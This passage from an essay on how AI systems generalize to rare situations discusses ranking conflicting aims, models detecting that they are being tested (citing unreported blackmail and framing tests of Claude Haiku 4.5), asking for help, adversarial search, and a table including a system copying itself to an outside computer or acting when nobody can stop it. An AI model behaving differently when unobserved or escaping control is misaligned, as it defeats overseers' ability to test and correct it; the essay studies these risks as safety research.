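Designers can reply that they would train the system on many other conflicts. This is efficient if the system ranks its aims on a single scale, because 24 aims form 276 pairs that could conflict, but their ranking involves only 23 differences between neighbouring scores. Such scores predicted about nine in ten new choices in Brown and Young's mazes, but a 10% error rate would be far too high for conflicts in which one wrong choice is a catastrophe. Real priorities also depend on the situation. For example, a customer's privacy may outweigh a manager's convenience but not another customer's life. An aim that never came up in training also has no place in the ranking.

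Simulated scenarios can supply missing combinations, as long as the system doesn't treat them as simulations. Anthropic has already run into this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage from the model's system card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic chose not to report full results from its tests of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it was being tested. The tests were also many similar variants of three core scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust them to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

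Developers can try to make scenarios more realistic, for example by taking a real conversation and having the model under test rewrite the last reply. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues checked whether this removes the traces of the model that wrote the original replies. Even after the models under test had replaced the last nine messages, the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Rewriting a few messages therefore leaves detectable signs, though such scenarios may still be useful. Li and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers suppressed or strengthened a model's internal signals of test awareness, which changed its behaviour on safety tests. If suppressing these signals removes only the awareness, it would let developers see how a model acts when it takes a simulation for real.

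### Asking for help

Another reply is that a system doesn't need to know the right action in every situation if it knows when to ask. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in its way. Its training is consistent with breaking vases being bad, fine or even good. Better generalization can't settle the question, because the training data contain no answer. People could settle it by supervising constantly, but they are too slow to check every action of many agents. The agent should therefore notice when it is unsure and ask, or fall back on something safe, such as doing nothing.

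This idea has some support. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can come to perform as well as its human mentor while asking for help less and less often, even where mistakes are irreversible. They have also tried a simple version with language-model agents, telling them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm. This raised the agents' safety score by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness score by 0.03.

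It is hard for an agent to recognize when it should ask for help. In CoinRun, elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs failed to detect that the coin had moved, while a crude rule of asking for help when a level took unusually long did better. That rule works because an agent that misses the coin has time to try again. It would not stop an agent from quickly making an irreversible mistake.

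A system with a wrong goal might also have a reason not to ask. Supporters of the approach answer that training should include asking from the start, so that the system learns to be uncertain about what people want and to treat their answers as information about it. This habit would also have to carry over to rare situations, so the question about recombination applies to it too. Asking may be an easier case, because the system has to learn one response to many unfamiliar situations instead of the correct action in each.

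### Planning for the worst case

Some safety researchers argue that designers should aim for a system that never fails catastrophically, even on inputs unlike its training data, instead of one that does well on average. They distinguish failures of competence from failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm. The second kind is more dangerous but may be easier to look for. Training makes a part of a network intelligent only by using it, so a system that does harm skilfully must use abilities it exercised in training.

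A skilful harmful plan is also a new combination of familiar elements, so the hopeful argument gives reason for concern too. The better a system recombines its abilities, the more capable it will be in a rare situation, whichever goal it pursues there. The relevant parts of the network must also have been active in training, perhaps checking whether conditions were right for acting differently, so developers can look for that activity.

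One approach is to search for inputs that make the system fail, then train on them. This search may never find every kind of failure. If finding the $N$th kind takes $2^N$ seconds, a year of searching finds 24 kinds and a thousand years finds 34, but a large and varied world may still produce the 35th. The search also requires someone who can recognize a catastrophic output, which becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than its overseers.

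A mathematical proof could in principle cover all inputs, but it needs an exact statement of what counts as catastrophic, and nobody knows how to write one for the real world. Researchers can also study a network's internal activity for signs that it would behave differently under other conditions. If developers then repeatedly train away the problems they find, they may be left with the ones they can't understand. The methods may work better together than alone, but they still offer no guarantee.

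### Four types of rare situation

What we should expect of a system depends on what makes the situation rare. Each judgement of strength below applies to the prediction in its row.

| Type | Example | What the evidence predicts | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar elements in a new mix | An ordinary request arrives with a tool that the system has used only for other requests | Skill usually carries over if training covered many combinations. Good conduct can carry over too, but less reliably, especially if the right action depends on several elements jointly | Good for recognizing and drawing. Moderate for conduct, from a few experiments in which good behaviour carried over in some cases and not in others |
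| A rare element | A user argues that the system should copy itself to an outside computer, which happened in one training task in 100,000 | The system stays competent but may pursue a proxy goal, unless training concentrates on such cases | Good in small games, where ordinary training needed shares of up to about 10%. Weak for language models, because nobody has measured comparable shares |
| An absent element | The system has a real chance to act with nobody able to stop it | Training does not settle what the system does. If it can't tell the situation from a simulation, it should behave as it did in training. If it can, its behaviour may change | Good evidence that models can often recognize tests. Weak evidence on how much this changes what they do |
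| A first conflict of goals | Keeping an employer's secret would let a customer come to harm | The system may choose consistently, but its training history and design determine the choice, which may not match its designers' priorities | Moderate, from many agents in one kind of maze. Untested for conflicts with high stakes |
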